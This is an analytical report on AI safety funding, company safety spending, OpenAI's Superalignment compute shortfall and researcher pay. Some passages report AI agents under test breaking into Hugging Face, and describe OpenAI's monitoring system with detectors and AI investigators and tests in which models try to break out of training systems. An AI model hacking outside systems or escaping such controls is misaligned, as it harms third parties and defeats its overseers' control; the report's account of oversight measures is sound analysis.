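Academics can apply to several public programmes. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI. The AI Security Institute runs a separate programme, the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, and nobody has published how much each one gave. A professor with a grant from the project may be partly funded by companies.

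In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, to which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The NSF now also runs AI Forge with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI Forge pays for university research on interpretability and on keeping AI systems under control, and its latest round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million. Transformer's report that federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research is therefore slightly too pessimistic now, though the awards are small compared with the grants to Redwood or Resolution.

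Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds academics. In 2025 it gave a little over $10 million to 27 AI safety projects, or roughly $380,000 each. The total was about a sixteenth of the Resolution grant. The bulletin's guess for its 2026 giving is $20 million. The foundation closed three calls for proposals between May and August and had named no winners by 1 November, although it had promised decisions on two of them by the summer. Such delays make it hard for professors to tell doctoral students whether there is a place for them.

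Companies offer academics equipment as well as cash. NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. This could help university researchers run large experiments, which are now a reason for them to move to industry, but they can't use it to pay salaries.

Nearly all of this funding is for computer science. A legal scholar who studies liability for AI accidents would have little to propose to a programme on interpretability. Such scholars have had to rely more on general university budgets and private donors. Some large awards do go to less technical academic work. Open Philanthropy's list includes a $3.6 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study AI trends and impacts. If the complaint that academics are neglected is right, it applies mostly to those outside computer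 science.

Most of the donors so far have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Older foundations without these ties have also begun to fund work on AI. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together leading scientists from different countries. Packard also belongs to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that pledged $500 million over five years in October 2025.

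That pledge averages $100 million a year, more than any funder in the bulletin except Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. Adding that amount to the 2025 total would reduce Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to about 61%. Whether it belongs in the total is debatable, because the coalition's interests include education, culture and jobs, and much of that work has little to do with catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks of AI risk mainly as harm to workers and democracy would count most of the money, and would see policy and academic work as considerably better funded.

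### The case that policy is not starved

The governance series omits the grant Open Philanthropy made in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The grant was $55 million over five years, nearly twice the size of the 2017 grant to OpenAI. The field's main funder was therefore willing to commit a very large sum to policy work at a university long before ChatGPT.

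The 2023 figures also fit badly with the idea that governance work is starved of funding. Governance received three-quarters as much as technical safety in the genealogy dataset, and governance analysts need much less computing power than people who train models. The dataset misses too many grants for that ratio to be exact, but it would be hard to reconcile with a gap of ten or twenty to one.

Several of the smaller funders lean towards policy. Astralis, which hopes to direct about $100 million in 2026, funds governance work in Europe and international cooperation in Asia. Macroscopic names only one AI programme, governance, though its budget of up to $100 million also covers other causes. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original donor, wants to support speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. These donors are small compared with Coefficient Giving,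 but a policy group that it turns down has more funders to apply to than it did a few years ago.

Newer figures suggest a shift toward technical work. Coefficient Giving's technical team gave $157 million in 2025. If governance had kept its 2023 ratio to technical work, it would have received nearly $120 million from the same funder that year. It may have received that much, but Coefficient Giving hasn't published a figure, and the largest grants it has announced went mostly to technical groups. Also, because CSET does research, its grant is little evidence of support for people who campaign for particular laws, which depends partly on tax rules.

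A funder may also give less to policy because it doubts that the work will help, not because it has overlooked it. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that it is hard to find intermediate goals that would clearly make a good outcome more likely. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the danger, but they might also give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster development could make politics calmer by making people richer, or it could leave too little time to prepare.

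But technical grants can backfire too. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought the grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight. If not knowing whether a grant will help or harm is a reason to be careful with a think tank, it was at least as good a reason to be careful with OpenAI, which went on to build some of the most capable AI models in the world. Coefficient Giving's doubts explain some caution about governance, but not a lower bar for technical work.

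### What happened when FTX failed

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. An estimate based on its grants database suggests that it gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, more than the $18 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in all of 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November and the fund closed. Many organisations that had received money after 11 August had to give it back.

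Repayment made this worse than an ordinary loss of funding. A group that loses a donor can usually finish the current year and look for another, but one that has already hired people with the donor's money and then has to return it must raise the same sum again. Redwood Research received $6.6 million from the Future Fund in July 2022, a few weeks before the cut-off, and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy during the year. The Future Fund, which no longer existed by Christmas, had provided more than a third of the combined total.

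The genealogy dataset compares about $160 million in pledges with the $18.7 million in AI safety grants that its compiler could trace by name. This comparison overstates the shortfall because the fund also supported other causes. More importantly, the grant records don't show how many projects closed or never started.

Coefficient Giving has a longer history and doesn't depend on a cryptocurrency exchange, so a sudden collapse of that kind is unlikely. But the field depends on it far more heavily. If Coefficient Giving had stopped giving in 2025, the other funders in the bulletin would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did to fill the gap.

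Funding can disappear even when a donor doesn't go bankrupt. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived and the fund's website no longer mentions it. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowship. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, many to individuals and new projects, made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. A successor has opened but had published no grants by November.

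Individuals can now apply for small grants from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has made more than 1,200 grants, almost all of them in 2026. Applicants for its smallest grants hear back in about five days on average. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 and has since handed BlueDot its programme for people changing careers, with a grant to support it. Although applicants now deal with BlueDot, a good part of the money still comes from Coefficient Giving.

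## What AI companies disclose about their safety spending

The grant totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety work. The companies may well spend more than all the philanthropic funders combined, but they publish too little for outsiders to check. The latest *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, none of which measures how much a company spends on its own safety research.

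### Staff, budgets and computing power

The institute asked companies to name their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. OpenAI named two leaders and eight lines of work, including interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, but gave no headcount. Anthropic named several teams but also gave no headcount. The Index shows no answer from Google DeepMind to this question, although the company answered others. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and its team works on product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a chatbot's restrictions.

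| Company | Safety staff | Annual safety budget | Computing power for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Team names only | Not given in the Index | About 6% of research and development use, for one week in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Team names only | Not given in the Index | A 2023 promise of 20%; a 2026 estimate of monitoring costs |
| Google DeepMind | Not given in the Index | Not given in the Index | Not given in the Index |

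In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research took about 12%, though the two categories may overlap because AI agents can also do safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. The current figures are Anthropic's own estimates for a single week, but it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

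That percentage is hard to convert into dollars. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes serving customers, so 6% of it, or $600 million, is an upper limit. If research and development took just a tenth of the total and the July week was typical, safety work would have used about $60 million of computing in the quarter, or $240 million a year. Even without salaries, Anthropic may therefore spend more on safety than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving's technical team gave in 2025.

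### What counts as safety work

Any such total depends on what counts as safety work. A company could reasonably include all of its training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or none of it. The method began as a safety technique, which Paul Christiano helped invent while working at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe it as a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. The Future of Life Institute's survey puts it under "immediate product safety", separate from forward-looking research such as interpretability.

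Suppose a hypothetical company devotes 2% of its research computing to interpretability and experiments with planted bad behaviour, 4% to filters and monitoring, and 12% to training on human feedback. Its safety share is 2% if only forward-looking research counts, 6% if filters and monitoring are included, and 18% if training on human feedback is too. The share varies ninefold depending on the definition, even though the work is the same. Headcounts have the same problem, because an engineer who collects human ratings might belong to the safety team at one company and the product team at another.

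Readers also need to know what total a percentage refers to. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that, where it monitored its models for dangerous behaviour, the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running them. This figure is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised to a research team three years earlier. Monitoring is a running cost that rises with use, and a company could spend heavily on it while doing very little research.

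### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would study how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a researcher at the company. OpenAI said it would give the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise was unusually specific for the time and suggested that a company might fund research with no foreseeable product.

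OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the share of computing power it was promised. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it received far less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

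Part of the trouble was that the promise was worded vaguely. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. If it meant the last of these, nobody could have shown before about 2027 that OpenAI was breaking it. The promise also covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year. If its computing power grew as fast, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two.

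The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. Another source said the team had been short of it from the start. If so, ordinary competition for chips would explain more of the shortage than the boardroom fight does.

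Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded Superalignment and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their shares in the company, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike's public account fits theirs. The case is good evidence that a safety team at a very rich company can still lack the resources to do its work.

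### OpenAI's rules since 2024

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by promising more testing of models under development, with less weight on theories about how to make future models safe. OpenAI's main rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework*, follows that approach. Under its April 2025 version, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second framework that explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

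In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. When it rebuilt its research systems to stricter security standards, it moved safety and alignment projects first. OpenAI wrote that the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that it was investing aggressively in alignment, but it gave no figure for the cost or the investment.

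In September OpenAI published early guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a distant goal. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that teams of the company's strongest models test the system by trying to break out of it.

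Under the 2023 promise, Superalignment depended on managers approving its requests, so they could withhold resources without announcing it. These rules require a review for the training run itself, which a manager who wants to go ahead has to deal with. But the requirement doesn't guarantee support for research that isn't needed to get the next model through review.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take extra computing power for safety work from its customers or from research into more capable models. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better services. Taking it from customers avoids this delay, and does less harm if they stand to gain a lot from the end of the rapid-development period, because they would then lose more by waiting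 for it.

In Gan's baseline, shifting customers' computing power to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both starting risks are assumptions, so the results aren't forecasts, but they suggest that the timing and source of safety spending matter. An annual percentage wouldn't show either. OpenAI's August pause slowed capability research, but the company didn't report how much computing power moved to safety as a result.

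### What a company can offer a researcher

A company can give researchers unreleased models, large-scale computing, skilled engineers and a direct way to get their work into the product. Outside money can buy some of this; Resolution's $160 million grant could rent many chips and pay many engineers. Several Chinese companies and France's Mistral publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can study how those models work inside. DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training.

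OpenAI's monitoring system is an example of work that would be very hard to do from outside the company. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and send suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A professor could invent such a detector using a published model, but running it on Astra, OpenAI's unreleased model, required access to the model's internals and managers willing to let an alarm interrupt training.

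Companies give few outsiders that kind of access. Anthropic gives deeper access only to a very small number of partners who test models before release, and OpenAI gives it only to trusted outside assessors. Testing a finished model for a few weeks is also different from changing how the company trains the next one.

Access to frontier AI also attracts people from outside computer science. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reported in June 2026 that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind, and that two philosophy professors had also joined DeepMind. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, joined OpenAI and described the move as "going in" to see the frontier of the technology. Transformer suggests that access may attract such people even more than the higher pay. That is a guess about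 their motives, but the appointments are evidence that companies also employ non-technical people to think about where AI is heading.

### Company money for outsiders

The Index also records what companies offer outside researchers. Several mentor people through MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers.

| Company | Mentoring | Money or credits | Access to models |
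|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four-month fellowship; MATS | Usually $1,000 in credits | A few testing partners before release |
| OpenAI | MATS | $7.5m to the Alignment Project; up to $1,000 in credits | Trusted outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | MATS | Fund of $5m–$15m a year | Possible for the fund's recipients |
| Meta | None found | None found | Outside evaluators before release |

The Future of Life Institute found no mentoring or grant programmes at the other five companies. Its figure for DeepMind's fund comes from a third-party directory rather than from Google, so it is less reliable than the rest. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's £27 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin* does not give this amount or those of the project's other backers.

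These are small sums for companies of this size. The credits pay for using a company's ordinary models, and $1,000 might cover a student's experiment but not a year of a laboratory's work. The Anthropic fellowship is worth more to a newcomer because it combines funding with supervision by the company's researchers. It also gives Anthropic four months to decide whether to hire the fellow.

The topics are mostly technical and close to the companies' own research. Anthropic's fellows can work on interpretability, AI security, the welfare of AI models, or "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. Mentors from all three leading companies cover similar topics. DeepMind's fund also covers "robust safety guarantees" and tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's credits are a partial exception, since they support studies of responsible deployment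 and effects on society. None of the listed programmes is for journalism or campaigning, though companies give to advocacy separately, as Anthropic did with Public First Action.

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues listed work that companies had little reason to pursue, including some of these topics. Model organisms were on the list, but Anthropic now offers the topic to its fellows, and mentors at all three companies supervise work on it. "Robust safety guarantees" may overlap with another item on the list, systems that are safe by design. None of the topics now on offer covers the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, even though the Hugging Face break-in involved AI agents working together. Donors who want to fund what companies neglect would benefit from checking such lists every year.

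### Whether insiders can change what ships

Critics of company safety work say that managers can cut or overrule it. Superalignment is the clearest case of a cut. Managers can also overrule a safety team without cutting its staff. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, but under the 2025 framework OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice. A board committee oversees those decisions. The Index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to reject the group's advice.

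Companies have also weakened their promises to pause. In the first version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment if its safeguards fell behind. In the second version it said only that it might, and in the third it dropped the commitment. The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also weakened or withdrew pledges to pause unilaterally. Staff who joined because of such a pledge had no way to enforce it. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that people at the company who focused on the safety of human-level AI were "being increasingly marginalized".

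Ball replies that decisions inside the companies will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise, so someone who cares about those decisions should be there when colleagues make them. The August 2026 pause gives this view some support. OpenAI's staff found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and the company held back its largest training run. But the pause also followed a serious break-in at another company, and it's hard to know whether the same staff could have secured the pause without the break-in.

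An economist who joins Anthropic may influence its plans, but everyone else loses an independent critic of them. Transformer compares such moves to those of officials who go back and forth between a regulator and the industry it regulates, and whose incentives may shift too subtly for anyone to notice.

People outside AI companies can also change what the companies release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, and later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. These decisions are a good reason to fund people who can advise government officials. But the officials couldn't retrain the models, so a researcher with a better training method still has to persuade someone at the company to use it.

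## Pay in companies, nonprofits, universities and newsrooms

Access to unreleased models may draw more people to AI companies than money does, but money is easier to measure. Job advertisements are a good public record of pay because many include a salary range. The ranges are wide, partly because one advertisement may cover several levels of seniority. Companies also offer equity (shares in the employer or options to buy them), which for some staff has been worth far more than the salary, but advertisements seldom list the amount.

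### Advertised salaries

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 for a job that includes testing safety techniques by training models to get around them. Applicants need a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but not a doctorate. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), a version Anthropic posted in June, gives the same salary range. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) list ranges that start below $350,000 and end at $445,000.

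Both companies also hire policy staff. Anthropic's *Public Policy, Strategic Advisory* advertises a job settling the company's position on disputed questions and explaining technical research to legislators. OpenAI's *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* (2026) advertises a job in San Francisco or Washington.

Nonprofit pay varies much more. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers up to $503,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, while FAR.AI offers up to $190,000 for a *Research Scientist*. FAR.AI's advertisement is undated, so it may predate the large grant FAR.AI received in September 2025. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that a university postdoctoral researcher earns around $50,000.

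| Job | Employer | Date | Salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | Anthropic | June 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| Misalignment researcher | OpenAI | April 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | Yes |
| Alignment oversight researcher | OpenAI | May 2026 | $250,000–$445,000 | Yes |
| Strategic policy adviser | Anthropic | 2026 | $265,000–$295,000 | Yes |
| Public policy manager | OpenAI | May 2026 | $171,000–$280,000 | Yes |
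| Technical staff, model evaluation | METR | 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | No |
| Research scientist | FAR.AI | Undated | $120,000–$190,000 | No |
| Postdoctoral researcher | US universities | May 2026 estimate | About $50,000 | No |

Pay varies too widely among nonprofits to treat them as one group. Before equity, the midpoint of METR's range is about $395,000, only 7% below Anthropic's $425,000 for alignment researchers. FAR.AI's midpoint is $155,000, little more than a third of Anthropic's. Some of the gap between the two nonprofits may reflect location, since FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries and METR wants its technical staff in Berkeley at least three days a week.

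The table doesn't cover think tanks, governments or newsrooms, so it doesn't show how much pay an analyst, civil servant or reporter gives up by not joining a company. For think tanks, grant sizes give a rough idea. A policy group with $200,000 a year, the bottom of Coefficient Giving's usual range for governance grants, couldn't afford even one Anthropic policy adviser.

### Policy and technical staff at the same company

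Comparing jobs within one company separates the effect of the work from the effect of the employer. At Anthropic, the midpoint of the policy adviser's pay range is $280,000, which is 34% less than the alignment researcher's. The top of the adviser's range is $55,000 below the bottom of the researcher's. Anthropic gives the same range as the adviser's for a government affairs job that involves running campaigns on legislation. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the adviser's lower pay, because Anthropic prefers at least eight years of experience for that job and sets no number for the researcher.

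The gap looks smaller in Europe. Anthropic offers £250,000 to £270,000 for an alignment job and €215,000 to €255,000 for a policy job in Paris. At €1.15 to the pound, the midpoint of the policy range is about 21% lower, though differences in local pay could explain part of that.

The gap between research and policy pay is less consistent at OpenAI. The midpoint of the salary range for its public policy manager is 39% below that for its misalignment researcher. But OpenAI offers $207,000 to $295,000 for *Model Policy Manager* and $302,000 to $335,000 for *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships*. The lowest salary for the second job is higher than the lowest for either research job. Judging by its title, it is also the policy job closest to OpenAI's products, where one would expect a company to pay most.

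A survey of people who work on AI governance, mostly making sure their employers follow the rules, found a much smaller difference. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, surveyed more than 1,600 people in spring 2025. Its *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) puts median pay in the technology sector at $221,000 for technical AI governance roles and $205,000 for legal and compliance roles, a gap of 8%. Few of these people run the kind of experiments Anthropic wants from an alignment researcher, so the technical staff in this comparison are a different group. The survey also provides little evidence about pay at think tanks, whose analysts study what the rules should be.

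Policy specialists generally earn less than alignment researchers at the same company, often by about a third. But the choice of employer can affect pay more than the choice of field. The lowest salary for a policy adviser at Anthropic is $75,000 above the highest for a research scientist working on alignment at FAR.AI, and the Anthropic job also comes with shares.

### Equity as pay

Companies mostly pay equity in two forms. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed now, so it gains value if the share price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share if they stay long enough. At Anthropic, employees earn most of these units over four years, a process called vesting.

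Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, in late 2026, showed how much equity pay can be worth. Its option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The company's filing doesn't list each person's holdings. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million each in vested equity. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each. Both firms modelled their estimates from public information and couldn't check individual holdings.

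How much employees gain from their shares depends heavily on when they joined. Anthropic's 2024 options let staff buy shares at an average of $1.30. Options from June 2025 had a price of $2.38, and by the end of that year a share was worth $17.66, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. The price set for the public sale was $83. If Anthropic had given two researchers $1 million in shares each, one at $17.66 a share and the other at $83, the first grant would have been worth $4.7 million at the public sale price and the second still $1 million. Hill's chief executive thinks someone who joined early in a very junior job should do better than a senior person who joined just before the sale.

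Equity is also harder to spend than salary. Employees other than founders can sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to 35% more after Anthropic reports its annual results. They owe tax, and the price may fall while they wait. Some could sell earlier, in an April 2026 share purchase described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Those who sold got $25.91 a share in cash, less than a third of the later price.

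Policy staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also receive equity. The advertisements don't list the amounts, so the gap in total pay between policy and technical staff could be larger or smaller than the gap in salary.

### Five years in three jobs

A hypothetical researcher has offers from Anthropic, METR and a university. Each offer pays the lowest salary the table lists for that job, fixed for five years: $350,000 at Anthropic, $286,000 at METR and $50,000 for a university postdoc. Anthropic also grants shares, assumed here to be worth $1 million, that vest over the first four years. All totals are before tax.

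| Job | Salary only | Shares keep their value | Shares lose half | Shares triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.75m | $2.75m | $2.25m | $4.75m |
| METR | $1.43m | $1.43m | $1.43m | $1.43m |
| University | $0.25m | $0.25m | $0.25m | $0.25m |

On salary alone, Anthropic pays 22% more than METR. With shares included, it pays 92% more if they keep their value and more than three times as much if they triple. The university pays a seventh of Anthropic's salary, or an eleventh of Anthropic's total pay if the shares keep their value. Five years at FAR.AI's lowest salary would come to $600,000, so choosing FAR.AI over METR could cost this person more in salary than choosing METR over Anthropic.

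The $1 million figure for the grant may be too low. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that, as of June 2026, Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion in expense for restricted stock units it had already granted. That is roughly $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 people who worked there in September. A grant of that size would bring the five-year total to $6.25 million, more than four times METR's. But the average includes very large awards to executives and a few star researchers, so most employees probably have less.

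The university figure understates academic pay in a different way. A postdoctoral job is temporary, and someone who became a professor after two years would earn considerably more than $250,000 over the five years. Salary ranges also leave out the value of tenure.

### Why a few researchers earn millions

Epoch AI estimates that annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers to more than $30 million for a few company researchers, at least 600 times as much. The postdoctoral figure comes from National Science Foundation data, and the figure for professors comes from the 2024 Taulbee survey of computer science departments. For ordinary researchers at frontier companies, Epoch AI used OpenAI pay on Levels.fyi, a website that collects reports of technology workers' pay. For the highest-paid researchers, it used news reports. The estimates are rough and cover total compensation,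 so the top of the range isn't directly comparable to an advertised salary.

Epoch AI argues that a small difference in ability could explain the stars' pay, even if they are not hundreds of times better at research. It draws on the economist Sherwin Rosen's idea of a "superstar effect", which needs two conditions. One person's work must reach a large market, and several weaker workers must be a poor substitute for one excellent worker. Actors meet both conditions better than truck drivers do. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

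AI research seems to fit as well. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a star from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, since they find the same two results. The star's extra result goes into a model that close to a billion people use, so even a slight improvement may be worth a great deal to the company.

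Top researchers are also paid more because they know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and because many of them manage teams. Companies that believe they are in a race may pay almost anything for a slightly better chance of winning, which could explain the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered to OpenAI's staff. Epoch AI says that nobody has a good measure of researcher quality, so it's hard to tell how much of the spread in pay comes from the superstar effect. Companies may also be wrong about how much top researchers matter.

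Epoch AI's estimates cover AI researchers in general, and its examples of star talent involve designing algorithms and large training runs, so they apply more to people who make models more capable than to people who make them safe. An alignment researcher whose method improves a popular chatbot might earn similar pay, but one who studies a danger that customers never notice probably wouldn't, even if the work were just as good.

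The same reasoning helps to explain pay in newsrooms. An investigation of an AI company can reach millions of readers, and five average reporters may not replace one who has the right sources. Both of Rosen's conditions could therefore hold, but the newspaper keeps too little of a scoop's value to pay its reporter a star's salary.

### Skills, revenue and preference

Ordinary technical staff earn $300,000 or $400,000 partly because engineers with the right skills are scarce. The superstar effect can't explain their pay. METR (2026) offers $285,548 to $428,581 for an engineer to run its cloud systems. The job requires eight years of experience with cloud infrastructure, but familiarity with AI safety is only "nice to have". METR doesn't sell a chatbot, so the salary must reflect what such engineers could earn elsewhere. A specialist in liability law who wants to work on AI risk may also have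 good offers from law firms. A think tank that can't match them would have to find someone cheaper.

Revenue also raises pay, even for people with no machine-learning skills. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job managing calendars, conference logistics and expense claims. The salary was $140,000 to $190,000, with equity as "a major component" of total pay. FAR.AI offers its research scientists less, $120,000 to $190,000 with no equity, though the job requires a doctorate or several years of research experience.

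Anthropic's revenue reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It still made an operating loss of $693 million in the same period. It therefore depends on investors who expect profits later, as well as on revenue from customers, to pay its staff. It can also reward them with shares, without spending cash.

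People may also accept less money for work they prefer. The economist Scott Stern tested this in a 2004 study of postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had received several job offers. He compared the offers each person had received and found that jobs with more scope to do science, for example those that let biologists publish their findings, paid less. The result held when he looked only at jobs outside universities.

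Stern's result depended on comparing the offers each person received, which allowed for differences in what people could earn. In an invented example, an outstanding biologist can earn $100,000 in a job that forbids publishing or $90,000 in one that allows it, and an average biologist can earn $70,000 or $60,000. Either would give up $10,000 by choosing the job that allows publishing. But if the outstanding biologist chooses that job and the average one chooses the job that forbids it, someone comparing only their salaries would find that the biologist who can publish earns $20,000 more.

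Salary comparisons in AI risk work have the same weakness. If Anthropic hires people who could earn high pay anywhere, the pay gap between Anthropic and FAR.AI overstates what a typical FAR.AI scientist would gain by moving. A better test would be to compare all the offers people received when they entered the field, including the ones they turned down. It would also have to account for researchers preferring different jobs. Some would take a pay cut to avoid helping a company build more powerful AI, while others think a company is the best place to make AI safe and get paid more for the job they prefer.

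### Nonprofits that compete on salary

Some nonprofits no longer ask technical staff to accept much lower salaries. METR's older form for general applications describes its pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs, excluding equity, and lists only a few benefits, such as health insurance. On its *Careers* page, METR now promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", 21 weeks of parental leave and matching retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary. The advertised salary ranges are mostly consistent with this.

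Coefficient Giving is pushing for higher salaries at its strongest grantees and doesn't think every organisation should grow, so the pay gap is likely to narrow most at groups its grantmakers already admire. A think tank or newsroom without such a grant will have to compete for staff against those that have one.

Higher salaries also mean fewer people for the same money. A policy group with $2 million a year for salaries could employ seven people at $280,000, the midpoint of Anthropic's range for a policy adviser, or twelve at $155,000, FAR.AI's midpoint. If the higher pay only persuades the same people to stay, the group has five fewer staff. The extra pay may be worth the money if it attracts someone who can get a law passed.

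Nonprofits cannot offer shares, so to match the $1 million share grant in the five-year example, METR would have to pay an extra $250,000 in cash a year for the first four years. That would nearly double its lowest salary for evaluation staff.

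## Policy work in tax law, lobbying filings and staff counts

Policy groups can't offer shares either, and US tax law gives donors less reason to support lobbying than research. Many people in AI safety see the tax rules as a main reason advocacy is short of money. The rules do matter, but they allow more advocacy than donors often assume.

### What charities and campaign groups may do

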